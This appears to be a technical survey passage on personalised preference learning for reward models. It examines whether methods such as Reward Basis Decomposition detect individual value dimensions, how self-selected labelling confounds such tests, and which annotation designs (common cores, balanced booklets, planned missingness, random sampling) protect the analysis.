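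In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, over 89% of the distinct phrases belong to one of the 21 categories. They describe this figure as the share of preference variation across individuals that the categories capture, but it doesn't measure variation between people because the analysis never compares one person's choices with another's. The most common category, clarity, applied to 48% of the choices, but people may all value it equally.

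The number 21 also depends on the 1% threshold and on how the categories are defined. GPT-4o had to phrase each reason as wanting more of something, so thoroughness and conciseness became separate categories, although they may be opposite ends of one dimension.

Two results suggest that the categories describe real properties of answers. When 50 raters saw the choices and a list of possible reasons, they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on choices labelled "concise" made its answers 60% shorter. But Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test whether the categories predict an individual's choices better than a single reward model does.

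Principal components of pooled choices have a similar limitation. Let Δ be the embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let m be the average of Δ over all choices. The components come from the covariance matrix

E[ΔΔᵀ] − mmᵀ

If someone had made the opposite choice, Δ would become −Δ, but ΔΔᵀ would stay the same. The choices therefore affect the components only through m, which represents what people prefer on average. Everything else in the matrix describes how the answers differ. If the answers in a dataset vary mainly in length, the first component will probably be length, even if nobody cares about it.

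More elaborate methods can't recover people's positions from anonymous choices either. Suppose people choose the shorter of two answers half of the time. Half of them might always prefer short answers and the other half long ones, or everyone might pick at random. The pooled data would be the same. With two choices linked to each person, 100% of people would choose the same way twice in the first case and 50% in the second. Pooled choices can still suggest directions worth testing, and a few linked choices per person could then show whether people differ along them.

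### Personal terms that predicted nothing

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, which allows a direct test of whether people differ. They used Community Alignment data from 200 people who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 basis directions, five times each.

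The method's accuracy on held-out choices was 3.0 percentage points higher than the pretrained reward model's, while that of LoRe with five or more directions was 3.2 points lower. The gain came entirely from the shared part. Accuracy with and without the personal deviations differed by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the direction fitted to a person predicted their choices about as well as the direction fitted to another person chosen at random.

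The penalty chosen in tuning was 1,000 times as strong for the personal deviations as for the shared part, which could have caused this result. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine penalty strengths. Even with no penalty on the deviations, the difference was −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Restricting the analysis to the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't produce a gain either.

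Another test used 60 people whose data were not used to fit the shared direction. That direction predicted 66.6% of their choices, compared with 63.8% for the pretrained model. Adding a personal deviation learned from five of a person's comparisons gave 65.4%, and using 50 comparisons gave 66.1%. At all four sample sizes tested, accuracy was slightly below 66.6%, by about as much as the difference varied between runs or somewhat more.

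Eldagla and colleagues checked that the method could detect personal preferences by testing it on 60 personas they had created to like and dislike different combinations of ten qualities. The personas made 14,400 comparisons in total. A single shared direction predicted 52.2% of these choices, while directions fitted to each persona predicted 91.1%. A persona's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting its choices than another persona's direction, on average over four runs.

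They also added an artificial preference to the real PRISM data. They divided the participants into two groups and replaced each pair's existing difference along a chosen direction of the embedding with a fixed difference that favoured opposite ends for the two groups. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only about 15 comparisons per person.

### Two readings of the null result

People in these datasets may have no stable individual dimensions of preference. They may agree about what makes an answer good, and choose inconsistently when two answers are about equally good. The shared direction worked as well for new people as for the people whose data it was learned from, which is consistent with this explanation. The planted preferences also rule out a simple software failure.

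Alternatively, people may differ, but too weakly for this method to detect with this amount of data, or in ways that the embedding doesn't represent as a direction. Eldagla and colleagues accept this possibility and limit their conclusion to what the method can recover.

The planted preferences were probably much easier to detect than real ones would be. In 4,096 dimensions, the difference between two answers typically extends only 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction. The weakest planted preference was about 32 times as large, at half the median length of these differences, and was present in every comparison. The synthetic personas also had consistent preferences, and the dataset left out pairs about which a persona was nearly indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of the personas to their own planted direction.

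The earlier limit for detecting a factor gives a rough idea of how weak a real dimension could be without showing up. With N people, n training comparisons each and d embedding directions, a personal dimension must change the log-odds of a typical choice by at least τ, where

τ² = √(d/N) / (nv)

and v is the average variance of a choice, a little over 0.2 here. For Community Alignment, about 135 of a person's 225 comparisons are available for training. If answers vary equally in all 4,096 directions, the dimension must move a typical choice from 50% to 60% to be detectable. For PRISM, with about 15 training comparisons from each of 1,029 people, it must move the choice to 68%. If only a tenth of the directions matter, these figures fall to 56% and 61%.

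A weak dimension would also barely affect accuracy. If a dimension typically moved the probability of a choice from 50% to 55%, knowing everyone's position on it perfectly would raise overall accuracy only from 67.0% to about 67.4%. That dimension could still matter to someone who uses a chatbot every day. The embeddings also come from a model trained to predict general preferences, so they may poorly represent the qualities people disagree about.

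Results from PersonalLLM are another reason for caution. Its simulated users were built to have different preferences, but when Lee and colleagues reran LoRe on them, it predicted fewer of their choices than a single reward model did. A factor model can therefore fail to improve predictions even when the dimensions exist. The null result is good evidence against strong personal preferences that are linear in these embeddings, but it doesn't show that people have the same values.

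Even a factor that improves prediction can be hard to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of a larger group of 941 people. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, yet their scores for answers correlated at 0.92. Different directions can therefore produce nearly the same predictions, so comparing vectors alone may understate how well a result replicates.

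Naming a learned direction adds another source of error. Researchers often compare the direction with a "concept vector", the average difference between texts a language model wrote to show more of some quality and texts it wrote to show less. When Eldagla and colleagues had two models write the texts for six concepts, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67. The two vectors for repetition pointed in opposite directions. The name given to a learned direction may therefore depend on which model wrote the examples.

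### When people write their own prompts

Selective labelling is another possible explanation for the null result on PRISM. The subjects people pick may reveal so much about their preferences that a shared model can predict their choices without personal terms.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem using causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. If people write their own prompts, a characteristic such as medical training can affect both the prompt and the choice. Medical experts ask more specialised questions and may also prefer more technical answers. Differences between choices on specialised and everyday questions may therefore partly reflect differences between experts and other people.

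The effect on a test like that of Eldagla and colleagues can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose half of the participants are medical experts, who choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time, and the rest choose it 30% of the time. The subject of the question does not affect anyone's choice, but experts mostly ask medical questions and the others mostly ask everyday ones. A shared model uses the subject but not the participant's identity, which a personal model does use.

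| Prompts on a group's usual subject | Accuracy of the shared model | Accuracy of the personal model | Gain from personal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | None |

People's preferences are the same in every row, but the gain from personal terms shrinks as the groups' subjects overlap less. When the subjects don't overlap at all, the shared model learns to favour detailed answers to medical questions, and the real difference between people becomes a hidden dimension. Held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal this, because each person's held-out prompts also come from their usual subjects.

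The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose everyone chooses the more detailed answer to 80% of medical questions and 30% of everyday ones. If 90% of each group's prompts are on its usual subject, experts choose the more detailed answer 75% of the time and the others 35%. A model that fits personal weights without allowing for the subject then finds a spurious dimension. If each group asks only about its own subject, the data match those in the last row of the table, so nobody can determine from the choices whether the person or the subject matters.

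Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state that, to separate the two, the analyst must account for every personal characteristic that affects both prompts and preferences, and positivity must hold among people who share the same characteristics. No project can achieve positivity for every possible text, so they propose the weaker condition that features such as subject, tone and length occur in all combinations. Even this can fail, for example if almost all answers to professional questions are formal.

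An embedding model can learn a preference for detail in medical answers if the embedding represents the combination of detail and medical topic. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the topics of the prompts could have taken the place of personal terms. This explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where many people judged answers to the same prompts. Separate results for those prompts would have been a useful check, but Eldagla and colleagues don't report them.

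Of the studies discussed here, only Kobalczyk and van der Schaar directly examine this kind of selection, and they include experiments on reward models that ignore it. Bose et al., Shenfeld et al., Vodrahalli et al. and Eldagla et al. did not test for selective labelling, and neither did Lee et al. in their main experiments. The 2023 imputation study examined the effects of filling gaps, not why the gaps occurred. The synthetic personas in Eldagla et al. all judged answers from the same pool, so the method's success in recovering them doesn't show whether it would work if people's preferences also influenced what they labelled.

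## Which labelling designs protect the dimensions?

Statistical corrections rest on assumptions about why people left some items unlabelled. A project that decides in advance who labels what can avoid many of these assumptions because the assignment procedure is known. The main drawbacks are that a fixed budget forces a tradeoff between the number of items and the number of labels per item, and that requiring annotators to label items they wouldn't have picked reduces their goodwill.

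### How many people label the same two items?

A factor makes people's labels on different items correlate, so the evidence for it comes from people who labelled both items in a pair. In the 60,000-label project, an annotator with 40 labels covers 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and 1,500 annotators cover 1.17 million, counting repeats. The 2,000 items form about 2 million pairs, so if the project assigns items at random, an average of 0.6 annotators label both items in a pair.

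Gao and Owen give a general identity for this count. If C_js is the number of people who labelled both item j and item s, and N_i is the number of labels from annotator i, then

Σ_j Σ_s C_js = Σ_i N_i²

The right-hand side depends only on how many labels each person gives. If everyone gives 40 labels, changing the design cannot raise the total overlap between items, but it can move overlap from some pairs to others.

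Suppose the project gives everyone the same 20 items, called a common core, and draws each person's other 20 at random from the remaining 1,980.

| Pair of items | Number of pairs | Annotators per pair, all items random | Annotators per pair, with a core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the core | 190 | 0.6 | 1,500 |
| One in the core | 39,600 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Neither in the core | 1,959,210 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

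No core item has missing labels. By the earlier detection limit, with one point of noise, a factor spread over the core items has to move their labels by about 0.08 points to be detectable, compared with 0.17 points when all 40 items are chosen at random. The other items drop from 30 labels each to 15, so a factor that affects only those items has to move their labels by 0.24 points.

The core also helps with the other items if they share its factors. Once 20 core labels have placed each annotator on a factor, the 15 labels on another item measure that item's loading with a standard error of about 0.26. But the core can't reveal a value that none of its items touch on. If a tenth of the 2,000 items concern religion, a random core of 20 has a 39% chance of containing fewer than two of them, which leaves no pair of core items that could show a religious factor. Drawing a few core items from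 every subject avoids this.

### Leaving some of the choice to annotators

Random assignment makes every propensity known (here 40 / 2,000 = 2%) and unrelated to anyone's opinion, provided that people label what they receive. A project can get much of this benefit by assigning only some of the items. Suppose each annotator labels an assigned core of 20 items, ten favouring each side, then chooses 20 more, all favouring their own side. Their 40 labels split 30 to 10, which gives their position a standard error of 0.18 under the earlier assumptions. If they had chosen all 40 items from one side, their position would be undetermined.

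Obtaining overlap after ratings have been collected can mean discarding most of them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared Community Notes written by their language model system with notes that people wrote on the same posts. The system had access to posts later than human writers did, so its notes had less time to collect ratings and received a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes. For a fairer comparison, they kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. That left 13,721 of 108,169 ratings, or about eight for each remaining note.

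X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In the full data, 13.07% of the system's notes and 18.02% of the human notes scored high enough for publication. When Li and Bakker recomputed the scores from the common raters alone, the shares fell to 2.40% and 1.89%. The system's notes still scored higher on average, 0.21 to 0.18, but few notes had enough ratings to pass.

These common raters had also selected themselves. Li and Bakker found that the common raters' political leaning was similar to that of other raters, but the measure of leaning came from Community Notes ratings, so selection could have distorted it too. They also point out that nobody knows in which order people read the notes, and that what someone learns from one note may change how they judge another. A designed core can show each annotator its items in a different random order, so that these effects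 average out.

### Booklets and forms

Educational testing has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Assessing what a country's pupils know may take hundreds of questions, but each pupil has time for only a few dozen. Matrix sampling gives each pupil a booklet with some of the questions, and the results describe the population, not individual pupils. The National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States works this way.

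Balanced incomplete blocks are the most even version. Every booklet has the same length, every question appears equally often, and every pair of questions appears together equally often. If each person labels k of n items and λ people are to label each pair, the number of people must be

λ n(n − 1) / (k(k − 1))

For 2,000 items, 40 labels per person and λ = 1, a balanced design needs at least 2,563 people, so the project's 1,500 aren't enough. An exact design exists for 1,681 items and 1,722 people with 41 labels each. Exactly one person labels both items in each pair, whereas random assignment with the same numbers would leave about 37% of pairs with no one labelling both. These missing pairs matter little for a factor spread over hundreds of items, since random assignment misses pairs regardless of their content. Balancing helps more when there are few items and the aim is to compare particular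 ones.

Using fewer items increases overlap much more than balancing them does. Suppose the project keeps 130 items and sorts them into 13 bundles of ten. It can then make 13 booklets of four bundles each, with every pair of bundles appearing together in exactly one booklet. About 115 people would label both items in any pair from different bundles, and about 460 would label both items in any pair from the same bundle.

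Survey researchers call such deliberate gaps planned missingness. In the three-form design, everyone answers one common set of questions, and each form leaves out a different one of three further sets. With ten common questions and 15 in each further set, a respondent answers 40 of 55. Respondents get a form at random, so the gaps are unrelated to their opinions.

The table shows these designs applied to 1,500 people with 40 labels each. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes one point of noise and a factor that affects all items equally.

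| Design | Items | People who label both items of a pair | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 2,000 | 0.6 on average | 0.17 points |
| Thirteen booklets | 130 | About 115 or 460 | 0.09 points |
| Three forms | 55 | 500, 1,000 or 1,500 | 0.07 points |

A set of 55 items is often enough for studying opinions on a fixed list of statements. It is usually too small for a chatbot reward model, which has to score answers that nobody has labelled. A model that predicts loadings from 4,096-dimensional text embeddings would have only 55 texts to learn from. A reward-model project could use a small set of items to estimate where annotators fall on the factors, then collect the rest of its labels on varied texts.

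### A few people who label everything

The total overlap rises if some people label far more than others, because Gao and Owen's identity adds up the squares of each person's label count. Agarwal and colleagues propose a design in which everyone labels a core set of items and a core group of people also labels all the other items. For films, they suggest critics or very active viewers as the core people, and well-known films like those a service shows to new users as the core items.

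In the running project, labelling 20 core items for all 1,500 people takes 30,000 labels, and having 15 of those people label the other 1,980 items takes another 29,700. Every empty cell can then be estimated from a fully labelled block of 15 people and 20 items using synthetic nearest neighbours, a method that combines other people's labels. If five factors are spread evenly over this block and the noise is one point, the method's variance formula gives a typical error of about 0.8 points, compared with the earlier figure of 0.54 points for random gaps.

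An advantage of the less precise result is that volunteers can label anything else, or nothing else, without weakening the block. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this kind of guarantee needs about r/δ² times as many labels as one for random gaps, where r is the number of factors and δ is the error on a scale from −1 to 1. For five factors and an error of 0.5, that is 20 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their theory also requires many more core items than core people, but they suspect that this imbalance comes from their proof rather than the problem itself.

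The core group must include people who differ on each factor, but it doesn't have to be representative. If a tenth of the annotators hold some minority position, 15 people drawn at random will include none of them 21% of the time. The workload is also a difficulty, because at one minute per label, each core person would work for 33 hours while everyone else works for 20 minutes.

In a lighter version, only some annotators label items from a group other than their own. The earlier calculations showed that a handful of these bridging labels can align two camps' scales if the people who give them take sides. Similarly, in Truong and colleagues' simulations of Community Notes, the algorithm made fewer errors when raters chose notes from the other side. The result was qualitatively the same with the algorithm's helpfulness filter turned off, with 50 simulated datasets for each setting. But a project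 should assign bridging items at random to partisans of both sides, because volunteers will probably be moderates.

### Choosing informative items

Random items are wasteful when many of them reveal little. Let Δ be the difference between two answers' features, and p the probability that a person chooses the first. The Fisher information, which measures how much a choice reveals about the person's weights, is

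p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

Comparing two answers that differ twice as much along a feature gives four times as much information about that feature, if the probability p of choosing one over the other stays the same. As with yes-or-no labels, a choice that could go either way gives more information than a predictable one.

The probability p depends on the weights that the project is trying to learn. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, avoid this dependence by assuming that all the options are equally likely to be chosen. They can then choose a varied set of informative questions before any answers are collected. The mask is unrelated to people's opinions, as with random assignment, but each answer gives more information.

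In experiments on image generation, the method needed fewer answers than random question selection did. The answers came from artificial reward functions and from GPT-4.1-mini standing in for people, so it isn't clear how large the reduction would be with real annotators. The method also assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It selects good questions about those features, but wouldn't target a value they leave out.

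An adaptive procedure uses each answer to choose the next question. It can find the pairs a particular person is undecided about, but this makes the mask depend on the labels.

If the rule for choosing questions uses only recorded data, the missing labels are MAR by design, and an analyst who maximises the likelihood can ignore the rule. The project has to keep every label the rule used, including those from a warm-up round. If the rule also uses unrecorded data, such as how long a person hesitated, the missing labels may be MNAR.

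Recording the rule doesn't protect every analysis. Suppose everyone rates an opening item, and those who rate it above average also get a follow-up item. If both ratings would average 3 across the whole group, with a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.5, the plain average of the follow-up ratings collected will be 3.4. A regression on the opening rating recovers the correct average of 3 if the relationship is linear.

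Synthetic nearest neighbours can fail here too, because it requires the noise to average zero given the mask. People receive the follow-up partly because their rating on the opening item was high by chance. If everyone's true opinion were the same, the opening ratings of those who receive the follow-up would be 0.8 standard deviations too high on average. A recorded adaptive rule is therefore safe for likelihood methods but not for synthetic nearest neighbours, even though that correction was built to handle harder kinds of selection.

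An adaptive procedure also tends to select items that measure factors already identified, a risk that came up with the routing of comments in Polis. Reserving four of each person's 40 items for random assignment keeps every propensity at 0.2% or more and provides 6,000 random labels. An unsuspected factor may be detectable only in those labels, and by the earlier calculation it would have to shift them by 0.54 points to be detected.

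### One pool of answers for everyone

Personalised items can remove the evidence that people differ. Suppose one person likes frank answers and dislikes kind ones, and another has the opposite taste. A project writes a frank answer for the first person and a kind answer for the second. Each compares their own answer with a bland one and chooses the answer written for them. A single reward that adds a point for frankness and a point for kindness predicts both choices, so the analyst has no reason to give the two people different weights. If both had compared the frank answer with the kind one, they would have chosen differently, and no single reward could have predicted both choices.

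To avoid this, Eldagla and colleagues had all the artificial personas in their test judge the same pool of answers. They explain that if each persona judged only answers written for it, one direction that detects whom an answer was written for would separate all the data. Each of 60 prompts had 20 answers, a high and a low version for each of ten qualities, which makes 1,200 answers however many personas there are. For 37% of the distinct pairs of answers, one persona preferred the first and another the second. This is why a single shared direction did little better than chance in their test.

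The test set also consisted of whole prompts held out from training. Each persona made many comparisons on the same prompts, so splitting the data by comparison would have put the same answers in both the training and test sets. A model could then have scored well by memorizing which answers usually win.

A project with real people can build such a pool from a sample of their own prompts to keep the subjects realistic. Participants in PRISM normally judge only answers to their own messages, so even a few shared prompts per person would have let analysts compare their choices directly. However, a pool can only reveal preferences for qualities that vary among its answers. Eldagla and colleagues knew which ten qualities their personas cared about and had answers written to vary in each. A project with real people can't learn who likes formality if every answer in the pool is equally formal.

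### Random samples in Community Notes

Community Notes uses chance when it admits contributors. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, X described a network of 800,000 contributors and said that it admits applicants every week in a "fair and randomized process". This affects which applicants may rate notes. Once admitted, contributors can still choose which notes to rate, so random admission doesn't make the missing ratings random.

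X has also announced a check that comes closer to random assignment. When a note is about to count as helpful, its score is compared with the score it gets from randomly sampled raters, to find notes that do significantly worse with the sample. X describes this as protection against coordinated rating, but it could also detect ordinary self-selection, since both make a note's voluntary raters differ from contributors in general.

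The check needs a fair number of sampled ratings. In the data that Truong and colleagues used, ratings have a standard deviation of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of 30 random ratings then has a standard error of 0.09, so only a gap of about 0.18 or more would clearly exceed sampling noise. Sampled raters can also ignore the request, and those who answer may be the ones who care about the subject.

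Studying value dimensions requires a different sample from judging a note. If a million people each rated one sampled note, their ratings would contain no direct evidence of how opinions on different notes correlate. An analyst could estimate those people's positions from their voluntary ratings, but any distortion in the positions would carry over into the analysis. Sending each sampled rater several random notes would provide direct evidence without relying on voluntary ratings.

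### When people don't care about their assigned items

Assigned items are often ones that people would have skipped, and some annotators will refuse them or answer without thinking. Refusals are the easier problem, because the researchers know what they asked. If 10% of people refuse an item and 75% of the rest agree with it, true agreement is between 67.5% and 77.5%. In the earlier example of a voluntary table that was 2% full, the same 75% agreement gave a range of 1.5% to 99.5%. It therefore helps to provide a skip button and record each use, because without one, people who would rather not answer have to invent a label.

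Invented labels are harder to detect. If a random fifth of all labels are invented and unrelated to anyone's opinion, a factor that moves attentive labels by one point appears to move labels by only 0.8 points, and its variance falls to 0.64 of the true value. The project would then need at least 94,000 labels to detect what 60,000 attentive ones would show. Self-selection can weaken a factor even more. In the earlier example, when 90% of labels fell on people's own side, only 0.36 of the variance was left to show the disagreement. Labels invented at the same rate everywhere also weaken all factors equally and create no false ones.

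Carelessness probably varies, though, since people pay more attention to subjects they care about. Suppose a share a_ij of annotator i's labels on items like j are attentive, and the rest are coin tosses between agreeing (1) and disagreeing (−1). The expected label is then a_ij m_ij, where m_ij is the annotator's real average opinion on those items. This is the same kind of cell-by-cell product that created false dimensions when analysts filled gaps with averages.

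In the earlier example about public spending, four people's opinions varied along a single dimension, but two of them followed housing and two followed health. If they now label every statement, but half of their labels on the topic they don't follow are coin tosses, the expected table has singular values of 3 and 1. The second value corresponds to a spurious dimension that separates housing from health and is a third as strong as the real one, even though no labels are missing.

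Difficulty matters as well as interest. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters' aversion to effort could undermine Community Notes. It reports that when a post's claim is harder to check, raters more often object that a note misses key points, but they don't object more often to its accuracy, sources or bias. The effect is small, but it suggests that labels on difficult items can partly reflect how complete an answer feels. If raters avoid effort, random assignment gives them more difficult items than they would choose.

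A project can measure uneven attention by asking people to label a few items twice, some time apart. If each of the 1,500 annotators repeats one item on a subject they follow and one on a subject they don't, the repeats use 3,000 labels, or 5% of the budget, and the project can estimate the noise variance for each kind of item to within about 4%. If the noise is much higher on the subjects people don't follow, a factor that separates those subjects may come from inattention.
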